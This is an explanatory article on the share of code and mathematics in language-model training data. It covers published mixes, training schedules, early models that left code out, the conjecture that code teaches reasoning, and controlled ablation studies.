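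The tokenizer also affects each source's share of the mix. The K2 team trained its tokenizer on extra examples of Python and JSON, a common data format, because the first version split both into too many tokens. With the new tokenizer, the same files take up fewer tokens and therefore a smaller share.

### The share of code

Code made up about 4.5 percent of the training mix for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 and 17 percent for Llama 3 in 2024. The total training data also grew, from 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, so the amount of code rose from roughly 90 billion tokens to 2.5 trillion.

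Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, put the usual share at 10 to 30 percent. They offer this as general background and do not cite a survey. The published figures since 2024 are mostly near the lower end of the range:

| Model | Code in the main stage | Code in later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 15% | not stated |
| LLM360 K2 (2025) | about 10% | 30% |
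| Olmo 3 (2025) | 6.9% | 20% |
| A.X K2 (2026), by content | 8.6% | 18.8%, then 9.1% and 7.7% |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 13.4%, or 25% with synthetic text about code | not stated |

The first two rows come from *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) and *LLM360 K2* (2025). LLM360 K2 is an earlier model in the K2-Horizon line. Its developers used only half of their available code in the main stage, to keep code at 10 percent of the mix. In the later stage, which also trained the model on longer documents, they raised mathematics from 1 to 40 percent.

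These figures support a large rise in code's share of the training text between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but not a steady rise in the main stage of training since then. Several models use a larger share of code later in training, and some developers now add a lot of synthetic text about code. The table covers only developers who publish their shares, so code may make up much more of the training text for the leading closed models.

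### Olmo 3's schedule

Olmo 3 has one of the best-documented schedules. Ettinger and colleagues trained the version with 32 billion parameters in three stages before post-training:

1. In pretraining, the model saw about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. This took about 45 days.
2. In mid-training, they ran two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each, with different random seeds, and averaged the resulting parameters. The averaged model scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher on mathematics than the separate copies. This stage took about a day and a half.
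3. In a further 100 billion tokens, the model trained on longer documents, many of them scientific PDFs. This raised the length of text it could process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens and took about one more day.

Code rises from 6.9 percent of the mix in pretraining to 20 percent in mid-training, and mathematics from 2.6 to 19.2 percent. But mid-training is so short that most of the model's training code still comes from pretraining. The full pretraining mix contains 409 billion tokens of code, compared with 20 billion in mid-training.

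Other developers have made this late period much longer. K2-Horizon's larger models train on about 1.9 trillion tokens between pretraining and post-training, in four stages with increasingly long documents. Starting with the first stage, the data includes records of AI agents using tools to complete tasks. DeepSeek also adds agent data in mid-training to improve coding.

### Why some data comes last

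One reason to save a dataset for mid-training is that it is small. Ettinger and colleagues' synthetic mathematics collection has 10.7 billion tokens and makes up 10.7 percent of their mid-training mix, but one pass through it would have been less than 0.2 percent of the pretraining tokens. They use a source in pretraining only if it can supply enough text to affect the model at that scale.

They also keep questions with answers, chat examples and similar text out of pretraining because such text strongly affects benchmark scores, which would make it harder to tell whether changing the web pages or code had helped. Adding this text late also prepares the model for post-training, where it has to follow instructions and write out its reasoning.

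Developers can also test data for the late stage of training with little compute, by continuing a partly trained model on several different mixes instead of repeating the compute-heavy first stage. The Olmo team calls its short tests microanneals. The standard version is a fixed-budget comparison between one copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens from a new dataset plus 5 billion tokens of web pages, and another copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages.

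### What the tests showed

In one microanneal of 5 billion tokens, synthetic reasoning about mathematics and programming improved two scores compared with web pages alone. GSM8K rose from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran two full-length tests with lopsided mixes. One left out mathematics, code and reasoning traces (worked solutions with the intermediate thinking written out). The other left out instruction data and questions with answers. The table gives average scores on groups of benchmarks.

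| Mid-training mix | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Answers in own words | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |
| No mathematics, code or reasoning traces | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| No questions, answers or instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |

Without mathematics, code and reasoning traces late in training, the model scored about 30 points lower on mathematics and 19 lower on code than with the final mix. Its other scores stayed within a point, so including the technical text did them little harm, at least at these proportions. The test removed all three kinds of text together, so their separate effects are unknown. The model had also already seen code and mathematics in pretraining.

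In another full-length test, the researchers removed only the reasoning traces and instruction data and kept the total number of tokens the same. Scores fell in every group, with the largest drop in mathematics, from 48.7 to 43.1. So the data meant to prepare the model for post-training also improved its scores before post-training.

Some of these gains probably come from practice with the tests' style of question. One of the mathematics datasets contains 100 new problems modeled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Nvidia similarly generated questions for Nemotron 3 from the training portions of many public benchmarks. In a test with 100 billion tokens of late training, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the questions cover the same skills without reproducing test items, but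 a model can still get better at a format without learning much more science.

Small details of the data used late in training can have large effects. When the Olmo team included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the GSM8K score dropped from 49 to 0 because the model kept writing the markers in its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46. The K2 team had a similar problem with 2.3 million records of coding agents, where the project was always in a folder with the same name. The model learned to look there, and its pass rate fell by 40 percent when the project was somewhere else.

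There is also direct evidence that the order of the data matters. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens did 3.4 percent better when the data moved from varied text to high-quality text than when the order was random. Developers haven't settled on when to make the change. Nvidia switched to the second mix 60 percent of the way through training for Nemotron-H, 94 percent for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), 80 percent for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and about 75 percent for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

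A data mix that works late in training for one model may not work for another. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers added Olmo 3's long-document data to their own mix and kept everything else the same. Their model's score on RULER, a test of handling long texts, fell by 2 to 3 points. Most of the mixes they tried gave very similar results.

### What closed developers say

In an October 2024 document about its technology, OpenAI describes its models' training data as information "such as text, images, audio or video". It doesn't give the share of code, mathematics or anything else. Anthropic and Google also describe their data by general category, such as public web pages and licensed or synthetic material, without saying how much each domain contributes.

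In November 2026, OpenAI released a chart of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict held-out code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls this "great and rare transparency". The chart shows that prediction has kept improving, but it doesn't show why, since a larger model, a longer run, better filtering or a heavier weight for code could each lower the loss. Raschka expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include.

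### The EU's training summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for this summary. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

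The form covers public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Developers also describe how they respect copyright holders' objections and remove illegal content. For web data, they have to list the sites that supplied the most, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. They describe the types of content in words and give the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest being over 10 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon would all fall into that band, though DeepSeek-V4 trained on 60 percent more tokens than Nemotron 3 Ultra.

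The form has no question about domain weights. If a developer lists GitHub among its main sources, readers learn that it collected code there, but not whether code made up 5 percent or 30 percent of training. A site high on the list may have had a low weight in the mix.

The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce it were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Those powers include requesting documents and evaluating models. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027, a date listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*.

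### What outsiders cannot know

Even a complete EU summary would leave out most of the details needed to understand how developers select training data. Outsiders do not know what share of a leading closed model's training was code or mathematics, how many times the model went through each collection, which text its developer saved for the end of training, how strict the filters were, or how much of the synthetic text resembled benchmark questions.

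Researchers can at least measure an open-weight base model's loss on chosen texts or check whether it reproduces test questions. Closed developers usually offer only the post-trained model, which makes these checks harder. If one closed model reasons better than another, the cause could be more code, better reasoning traces, a larger network or more reinforcement learning, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Evidence about the effect of code therefore has to come from published mixes and from models that researchers train to test it.

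## Which earlier models left out code or mathematics, and why?

Developers of early language models rarely set out to exclude code. The clearest case of deliberate removal is C4, the web dataset that Google researchers built in 2019 for T5. Meta left a large part of the Pile out of the training data for its 2022 model OPT, which removed most of the code. OpenAI never added a code collection to GPT-3's training data.

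### C4's curly-bracket rule

C4's developers started with one month of Common Crawl text and removed every page that contained a curly bracket, because many programming languages use the symbol and ordinary prose does not. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) groups source code with offensive language and placeholder text as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". Those tasks were translation, summarization, answering questions about a passage and tests of English comprehension, none of which involved programming or mathematics. The judgment therefore applied only to those tasks and was not a claim that code makes models worse.

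Many Python tutorials would have passed the bracket rule, because Python uses curly brackets less than JavaScript or C. But C4 also leaves out every line without closing punctuation, which few lines of code have, so these tutorials would have kept their explanations but lost most of their code.

The bracket rule probably removed a lot of mathematics too. LaTeX, the usual language for typesetting formulas, puts curly brackets around the parts of a fraction or a long exponent, so the rule removes pages that store such formulas as LaTeX. C4's developers mention only code when they explain the rule. FineWeb's developers still used the rule in 2024, and Petty and colleagues used C4 as the ordinary text in their experiments on code.

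### GPT-3's five sources

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources:

| Source | Weight | Unique tokens (billions) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 | 3.4 |

The weights add up to 101 percent because of rounding, but rounding doesn't explain the figure for WebText2, since 22 percent of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 epochs.

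None of the five is a collection of code or mathematics. OpenAI gave no reason for this when it described the mix, and explained only that it sampled more often from the sources it considered better. It may not have expected much from code. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's researchers found in an early investigation of GPT-3 that it could write simple Python programs, which excited them because they had not explicitly trained it to do so.

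### The Pile and OPT

Gao and colleagues included GitHub in the Pile because GPT-3 could complete programs plausibly even though its training data had no dedicated code collection, and they hoped that training on one would improve performance on such tasks. They included arXiv papers partly as a source of mathematical knowledge. They also added DeepMind Mathematics, a set of exercises in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other topics, because large models were bad at mathematics and a lack of mathematics problems in the training data might be one cause.

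Meta then left out much of the code and mathematics again. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, aimed to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance with models that other researchers could study. Their training text, about 180 billion tokens, combined news, stories and books from the training data of an earlier model, RoBERTa, with Reddit conversations and 8 of the Pile's 22 parts. They kept DeepMind Mathematics but dropped GitHub, arXiv and Stack Exchange. Those three make up about 22 percent of the Pile by weight, and all the parts they dropped make up about 61 percent.

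Zhang and colleagues give a partly technical reason for dropping parts of the Pile from OPT's training data. For each batch of text, training software computes a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter to improve the predictions. A spike in the gradient's norm, or overall size, means that the batch would push the parameters unusually far, which can destabilize training. In trials with 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile tended to cause such spikes. Zhang and colleagues dropped other parts that "were otherwise deemed unsuitable", and they don't specify which reason applied to which part. They give the same explanation for dropping the Enron emails, the proceedings of the European Parliament and the medical papers as for dropping code. Code may therefore have made OPT's training unstable, but Meta never said that it did.

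Later work points to repetition as one cause of such spikes, whatever the subject of the text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that many of the batches where spikes occurred while training OLMo 2 contained long repeated sequences. Removing every document in which a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times eliminated many of the spikes, but not all. Program and data files often contain long repetitions, so repetition may partly explain what Meta saw. If so, Meta could have removed the repetitive files and kept the rest of GitHub.

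The OLMo 2 developers also found that the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop causing spikes after they reshuffled the data. Trials on a model with 1.3 billion parameters were therefore an uncertain guide for one with 175 billion. Even without the dropped text, the loss of the largest OPT model diverged during training, and Zhang and colleagues had to go back to earlier checkpoints and lower the learning rate.

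Leaving out code did no visible harm to OPT on the tests Meta chose. Its average score roughly matched GPT-3's on a set of language benchmarks, but none of them required writing a program.

### Models that included some code

DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, took 3 percent of its training tokens from GitHub. Its developers wanted the model to "train primarily on text but still be exposed to code" (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). They fixed this share in advance and then compared seven combinations of weights for web pages, books and news, so they never tested whether more code would help. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 9 billion came from the GitHub collection of 422 billion. Measured in bytes, code made up only about 1.5 percent of the training text, because Gopher's tokenizer cut code into tokens of about 2 bytes, compared with more than 4 for prose.

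Gopher had no separate mathematics collection, and its preprocessing damaged formulas by lowering exponents to the main line of text, so a power could look like an ordinary number. The developers recommend against lowering exponents in future models. They also suspect that the tokenizer represented numbers poorly, which may help explain Gopher's weak results on DeepMind Mathematics.

About 5 percent of the training data for Google's PaLM (2022) was code, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Code*, an essay from an AI newsletter. For BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters from the BigScience research collaboration, the share was about 11 percent. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 174.7 gigabytes of code in 13 programming languages, almost exactly as much as the dataset's Spanish text. The developers followed AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, in choosing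 the programming languages, but they don't explain why they included code.

### Code in ordinary web pages

A model trained without a dedicated code dataset still learns from code on web pages such as tutorials, documentation and forum answers. Gopher's developers found that 0.33 percent of the tokens in their main web dataset came from GitHub and 0.28 percent from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. If GPT-3's Common Crawl text had the same proportions, the model trained on about 1.1 billion tokens from these two sites. Some of those tokens would be prose, but other sites would have supplied more code.

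The true amount depends on OpenAI's filter. A classifier scored each page from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to WebText, Wikipedia and books, and OpenAI then kept pages at random, favoring those with higher scores. By OpenAI's formula, a page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of being kept, and a page with a score of 0.5 had a 2.6 percent chance. A bare program listing probably scored low, but a tutorial in clear prose might have scored well.

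Gao and colleagues' experiments show roughly how much a filter can matter. They trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 gigabytes of text from a different source: the Pile, unfiltered English Common Crawl pages, and CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. CC-100's developers trained a language model on Wikipedia and discarded pages that the model predicted either too poorly or too well. The table gives bits per byte on held-out text, where lower is better.

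| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on unfiltered web pages | Trained on CC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.82 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| arXiv | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 1.52 | 2.62 | 3.18 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

Neither web dataset had a separate code collection, but the model trained on unfiltered pages predicted text from GitHub far better than the one trained on CC-100. The gap was much smaller on Wikipedia. Two models described as "without code" can therefore have been trained on very different amounts of it. Only models like those trained solely on text from before 1931 avoid this problem entirely, because there were no computer programs then.

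GPT-3 had evidently learned a good deal about code. Its largest version scored 0.56 bits per byte on GitHub (lower is better), the same as the much smaller model trained on the Pile. It did worse than the smaller model on DeepMind Mathematics, scoring 2.02 against 1.52, so its size did not make up for the math exercises missing from its training data.

### Early HumanEval scores

A model can predict code well and still fail to write a working program. OpenAI built HumanEval to test its Codex models, which it made by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports how often a single attempt passed the tests, as shown in the table. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models trained on the Pile.

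| Model | Parameters | Code in training | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | no code collection | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% of the mix | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of the mix | 11.6% |
| Codex | 300 million | 100 billion further tokens of Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 100 billion further tokens of Python | 28.8% |

The paper's abstract gives scores of 0 percent for GPT-3 and 11.4 percent for GPT-J. But the largest GPT model plotted in the comparison has 12 billion parameters, so the zero may not apply to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

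Comparing GPT with Codex is more informative than comparing it with GPT-J, because Codex has the same architecture as GPT and starts from its parameters. Codex did train on more tokens in total, but another 100 billion tokens of news and novels would be unlikely to teach GPT to program. GPT-J differs from GPT in much more than its GitHub text. Its training data, The Pile, also includes Stack Exchange, where many answers contain code.

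OpenAI also tested whether Codex benefited from GPT's earlier training on ordinary text. Models that started from GPT learned faster but, to the researchers' surprise, ended up no better than models trained on code from scratch. The researchers suggest that the Python dataset was so large that the earlier training stopped making a difference.

More code in the training mix does not guarantee a much higher score on HumanEval. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists BLOOM at 15.5 percent, only about 4 points above GPT-J, although BLOOM is almost 30 times as large and had a higher share of code. HumanEval tests only Python, while BLOOM's training was split among 13 programming languages and 46 human ones.

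### Did code teach GPT-3.5 to reason?

In 2022, researchers found that large language models often solve problems more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the GPT-3.5 models, solved 10.4 percent of GSM8K problems when asked for just the answer. When researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, it solved 40.7 percent. The original GPT-3 gained little or nothing from such prompts.

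In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to explain the difference in a blog post called *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* They conjectured that the newer models had learned step-by-step reasoning from code. Interconnects quotes their main evidence:

- The original GPT-3 had no code training and could not do chain-of-thought reasoning.
- OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-001 to follow instructions, but it reasoned much worse than the later models. Instruction tuning therefore did not seem to be the cause, which left code as the main suspect.
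- PaLM, with 5 percent code, could reason step by step, and so could code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model trained on code.
- GitHub's programming assistant Copilot could do it too, although it supposedly ran on a model with only 12 billion parameters.
- In HELM, a broad evaluation of language models, models trained on code did well at reasoning in ordinary language.

As a mechanism, they suggested that a model trained to predict code might learn to solve tasks step by step, as programs do. It might also learn to divide complex tasks into simpler ones, as in object-oriented programming, a common way to organize code.

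The evidence fits the conjecture, but it also fits other explanations, such as model size. PaLM's largest version had 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and researchers at the time thought that chain-of-thought reasoning appeared only in large models. Copilot shows that size can't be the whole explanation, if its model really was that small.

OpenAI's models also differed in how much data they were trained on. If code-davinci-002 received about as much extra training as Codex, it was trained on a third more tokens than GPT-3. Fu and colleagues put the Codex data at about 28 percent of GPT-3's training data, but they divided 159 gigabytes by 570 gigabytes, the size of the filtered Common Crawl text alone. Their figure is not the share of code in any model's training mix.

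Outsiders also cannot separate the effect of code from that of instruction tuning. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* reproduces the post's table of models, which lists code-davinci-002 as trained on both code and instructions. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes the model as GPT-3 with further training on code, and says instruction tuning began with its successor, text-davinci-002. If the table is right, the improvement could come from better instruction tuning, or from code and instructions together. The weak results of text-davinci-001 show only that OpenAI's earlier instruction tuning was not enough without code.

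A proper test would need a second copy of GPT-3, trained on the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text and then tuned on the same instructions. Only OpenAI could have made one, and it has not published such a comparison.

### Other comparisons of released models

Open models allow better comparisons, but these still don't isolate the effect of code. Petty and colleagues discuss Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama, and Google's Gemma and CodeGemma. In each pair, the developer trained the first model further on code to produce the second. These additive comparisons lack a control because nobody released a matching model trained on the same amount of extra prose. Each pair also provides only two data points, so it can't show how the effect changes with the amount of code.

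Petty and colleagues report that studies comparing released models have reached different conclusions about the effects of training on code. In one, models trained on code were better at tracking objects as a text describes changes to them. In another, they generalized better on tasks that depend on sentence structure. A third found no benefit on tests adapted from cognitive psychology. These results could all be right, since the tests differ, but any of them could also reflect a difference between the models other than code.

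### How the conjecture spread

Fu and colleagues left open whether training on code causes reasoning ability, and so did the first survey to discuss the idea. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) calls the training text the major difference between Codex and GPT-3 but describes the exact cause of the reasoning ability as "still elusive". By October 2023, however, *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models* stated as fact that GPT-3 lacks complex reasoning because it was not trained on code. Later reviews were more cautious. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists code, worked solutions and instruction tuning as possible sources of reasoning and calls for research on how much each contributes. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) calls the code explanation "one of the most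 popular theories".

The idea also reached people who build models. Fu and colleagues meant their post as a roadmap for reproducing GPT-3.5. In the Interconnects essay, a developer of the programming chatbot StarChat recommends training on code, partly because it appears to improve reasoning, but calls the evidence circumstantial. The developer also describes groups that train a model on code first and ordinary text afterwards, hoping the model will organize complex answers better on any subject.

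Petty and colleagues cite the conjecture among the observations that motivated their controlled ablations, but its effect on training mixes is harder to determine. The Pile, Gopher, PaLM and BLOOM all included code before the post appeared. Meta greatly increased the amount of code for Llama 3 afterwards, but by then developers also wanted their models to work as programming assistants, which was reason enough to add code.

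## What happens to other abilities when code is removed?

Comparing released models can't show what code contributes because they differ in too many other ways. Since 2023, researchers have trained their own models with and without code and compared them on tasks other than programming. Their results appear to conflict, largely because they defined code differently, replaced it with different text and tested different abilities. In one study, code improved reasoning by 8.2 percent. In another, it helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and in the most recent, it lowered mathematics scores by 14.38 percent.

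### Two early comparisons

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, divided the Pile's sources into nine groups. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full dataset and nine more that each left out one group, then trained every model further on question answering. One group combined code and mathematics and made up 19 percent of the data. Leaving it out lowered the average score on 27 sets of questions by 0.1, compared with 4.8 for leaving out Common Crawl.

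Some individual scores changed by more than that average, in both directions. Without code and mathematics, the score on common-sense questions fell by 5.8, while the score on contrast sets, which alter a question slightly so that the right answer changes, rose by 4.4. But the common-sense score fell whichever group was missing. Even leaving out social media and similar text, about 1 percent of the data, lowered it by 3.5, so the full-data model may have done unusually well on those questions. Each model was trained only once, and chance could account for changes of this size. Petty and colleagues also note that the experiment did not control for the amount of training data.

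In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model they trained on text and Python files with an existing text-only model of the same size. Their model scored higher on all four tests of reasoning outside programming, and they concluded that code significantly improves general reasoning.

Most of the gains with code were small. On a logic exam, the scores were 36.4 percent without code and 40.9 percent with it, consistent with 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22. On science questions, the difference was 0.1 points. The best evidence for a benefit came from analogies, where the score rose from 32.2 to 36.1 percent. However, the model with code had trained on about 60 percent more tokens and used a different tokenizer.

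Ma and colleagues then tuned both models on the same set of instructions, some of them about code. Afterward, the model with code did worse than the text-only model on science questions and analogies, slightly better on legal questions, and equally well on logic. Its only large remaining advantage was in writing programs.

### From no code to nothing but code

The largest set of experiments comes from the AI company Cohere. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their ordinary text came from SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books, papers and Wikipedia articles, after they removed its GitHub and Stack Exchange documents. Most of their code came from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed GitHub files. They also counted markup, such as Markdown and HTML, as code.

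One experiment compared six models with 470 million parameters, each trained on a fixed budget of 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent of the tokens, and ordinary text made up the rest.

One study measured reasoning as the average score on 11 tests of reading, common sense and easy science, including HellaSwag. The average peaked at 25 percent code, 3.4 percent above the model trained without code. It held up until code reached 75 percent of the mix, then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3 percent below the model trained without it.

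World knowledge scores, averaged over two sets of factual questions, fell as the share of code increased. They were 3.4 percent lower at 25 percent code, 31 percent lower at 75 percent and 86 percent lower with only code, because program files contain few facts about subjects such as history or geography. Programming scores rose almost linearly with the share of code.

At 25 percent code, the gain in reasoning and the loss in knowledge are the same size in relative terms, but not in points. A text-only model trained for twice as long scored 49.0 on reasoning and 9.5 on knowledge. If the scores in this experiment were similar, code raised the reasoning score by about 1.7 points and lowered the knowledge score by about 0.3 points.

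The experiment also doesn't locate the best share of code very precisely, because it included no models trained on mixes with between 0 and 25 percent code. Several published mixes, including Olmo 3's, fall in that range. A model trained with 10 percent code might have done as well on reasoning as one trained with 25 percent and lost less knowledge.

### Where the 8.2 percent gain comes from

Aryabumi and colleagues' best-known result, an 8.2 percent relative gain in reasoning, comes from a different experiment, in which the share of code changed during training. The model trained on 200 billion tokens that were half code and half text, then on another 200 billion that were 90 percent text. Code made up 30 percent of the total. The model scored 53.0 on reasoning, compared with 49.0 for a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone.

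Its other gains look larger as percentages than as points. World knowledge rose 4.2 percent, from 9.5 to 9.9, and programming improved twelvefold, from 0.4 to 4.8.

These models had not yet gone through a final training stage like the ones developers now use. Aryabumi and colleagues added a 40-billion-token stage with a falling learning rate and a mix of high-quality text, mathematics, code and instructions. The table gives the scores before and after that stage for all four of their training recipes.

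| Recipe before the final stage | Reasoning | World knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
| All code, then mostly text | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

The final stage, one-tenth as long as the earlier training, cut the advantage in reasoning from 4.0 points to 0.8, or 1.5 percent. The text-only recipe had slightly more world knowledge than the best recipe with code, and it beat the other two recipes on reasoning.

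The text-only model caught up after a final stage that introduced 8 billion tokens of code, along with mathematics and instructions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to code alone. The table does not include a text-only model whose final stage also lacked code.

Aryabumi and colleagues also ran the final stage without code on the model that had started with half code. Its reasoning did not improve, whereas the version with 20 percent code in the final stage gained 3.6 percent, or 1.9 points. This suggests that code in the final stage helped, at least for a model that had already trained on 120 billion tokens of it. Whether the same holds for a model never trained on a code collection is unknown.

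The order of the data may matter as much as the amount. The model trained on half code throughout used more code than the one that switched to mostly text, but it scored lower on reasoning before and after the final stage. The comparison with text alone is also imperfect because the text-only model trained in a single phase. A two-phase text-only model would have shown whether changing phases itself helped.

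The size of the models is another limit. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same pattern at 2.8 billion parameters, but the gains they quote at that size are relative to a model trained on half code throughout, not a text-only model. These gains are therefore more direct evidence for switching to mostly text than for including code.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

An average over 11 tests can hide gains on some and losses on others. Petty and colleagues used the fixed-budget and additive designs described earlier and fitted a separate line to each task's scores to see how performance changed with the share of code.

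Code helped most when the answer had a strict structure. In COGS, one of the tests, a model is trained further on examples and then translates English sentences into logical formulas. The test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways. In the easier ones, a word appears in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the subject when the model has seen it only as an object. In the harder ones, a whole phrase appears in a new position.

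The largest gains were on the harder sentences in a version of COGS with simpler formulas. The slope on this task was 14.7 points in the fixed-budget design, as mentioned earlier, and 16.5 points in the additive design. Models with code also did better than language-only models trained on the same total number of tokens, so extra training does not explain the result. In the original COGS, which has more complicated formulas, every model scored near zero on the harder sentences.

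In tests by Petty and colleagues, the models with code were better at working out which word filled which role in the sentence. The researchers also checked whether code helped by teaching the models to write tidy formulas, for instance with matching parentheses, and found that it generally did little to improve the matching.

Arithmetic also improved, especially for longer numbers. At a fixed budget, scores peaked when code made up 40 to 50 percent of the mix and declined above that. The questions were multiple-choice, and the options for one multiplication problem included "banana" and "house". A model could therefore gain points by ruling out bad answers, even if it couldn't calculate the right one.

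Models trained on more code did worse on other tasks. One was turning active sentences into passive ones, which, like COGS, requires combining familiar parts in new ways, but has answers in ordinary English. The models also did worse at finding the shared meaning of related words, working out what a speaker implied, reasoning about fantasy situations and answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has.

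These losses also appeared in the additive design, where every model trained on the same amount of ordinary language, so having less language to learn from cannot fully explain them. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of language may make a model less sensitive to linguistic structure even if the amount stays the same.

To test whether code helps overall, one study took each non-programming task in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, and fitted a line relating performance to the share of code in the training data. It then shuffled the shares of code at random and refitted the lines to estimate how much the slopes would vary by chance. On multiple-choice tasks at a fixed budget, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.005). But neither the average slope (p = 0.10) nor the lower quartile (p = 0.74) was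 clearly different from chance.

Code thus had a real effect on some tasks, and the tasks that benefited most did better than chance would predict. Petty and colleagues make a stronger claim in their own summary, that training on code tends to improve performance on BigBench overall. They recommend more code for chatbots than the Pile contains, but add that the best mix depends on what a developer wants the model to do.

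### Removing only pure code

Both of these studies removed whole collections of code. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the explanation around a program is what helps reasoning, so they designed an experiment to test pure code. They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

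The researchers' code domain contains standalone programs, mainly from GitHub, without comments or surrounding explanations. The mixed domain contains notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and fragments of HTML. The ablation removed the code domain but kept the mixed domain. To keep the total number of training tokens the same, the researchers increased the remaining domains in proportion.

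The ten trillion tokens are probably the size of the corpus, not the amount each model trained on. The appendix describes runs of 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step. At common sequence lengths of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, each run would use about 200 to 400 billion tokens, similar to the amount in the Cohere experiments.

The main models are mixtures of experts. The one with pure code scored 14.38 percent lower on mathematics on average than the one without. The effect was largest on difficult problems:

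| Test | Change when the mix includes pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |

Pure code also lowered scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, by a little over 2 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pure code improves programming but competes with mathematics and knowledge for the training budget.

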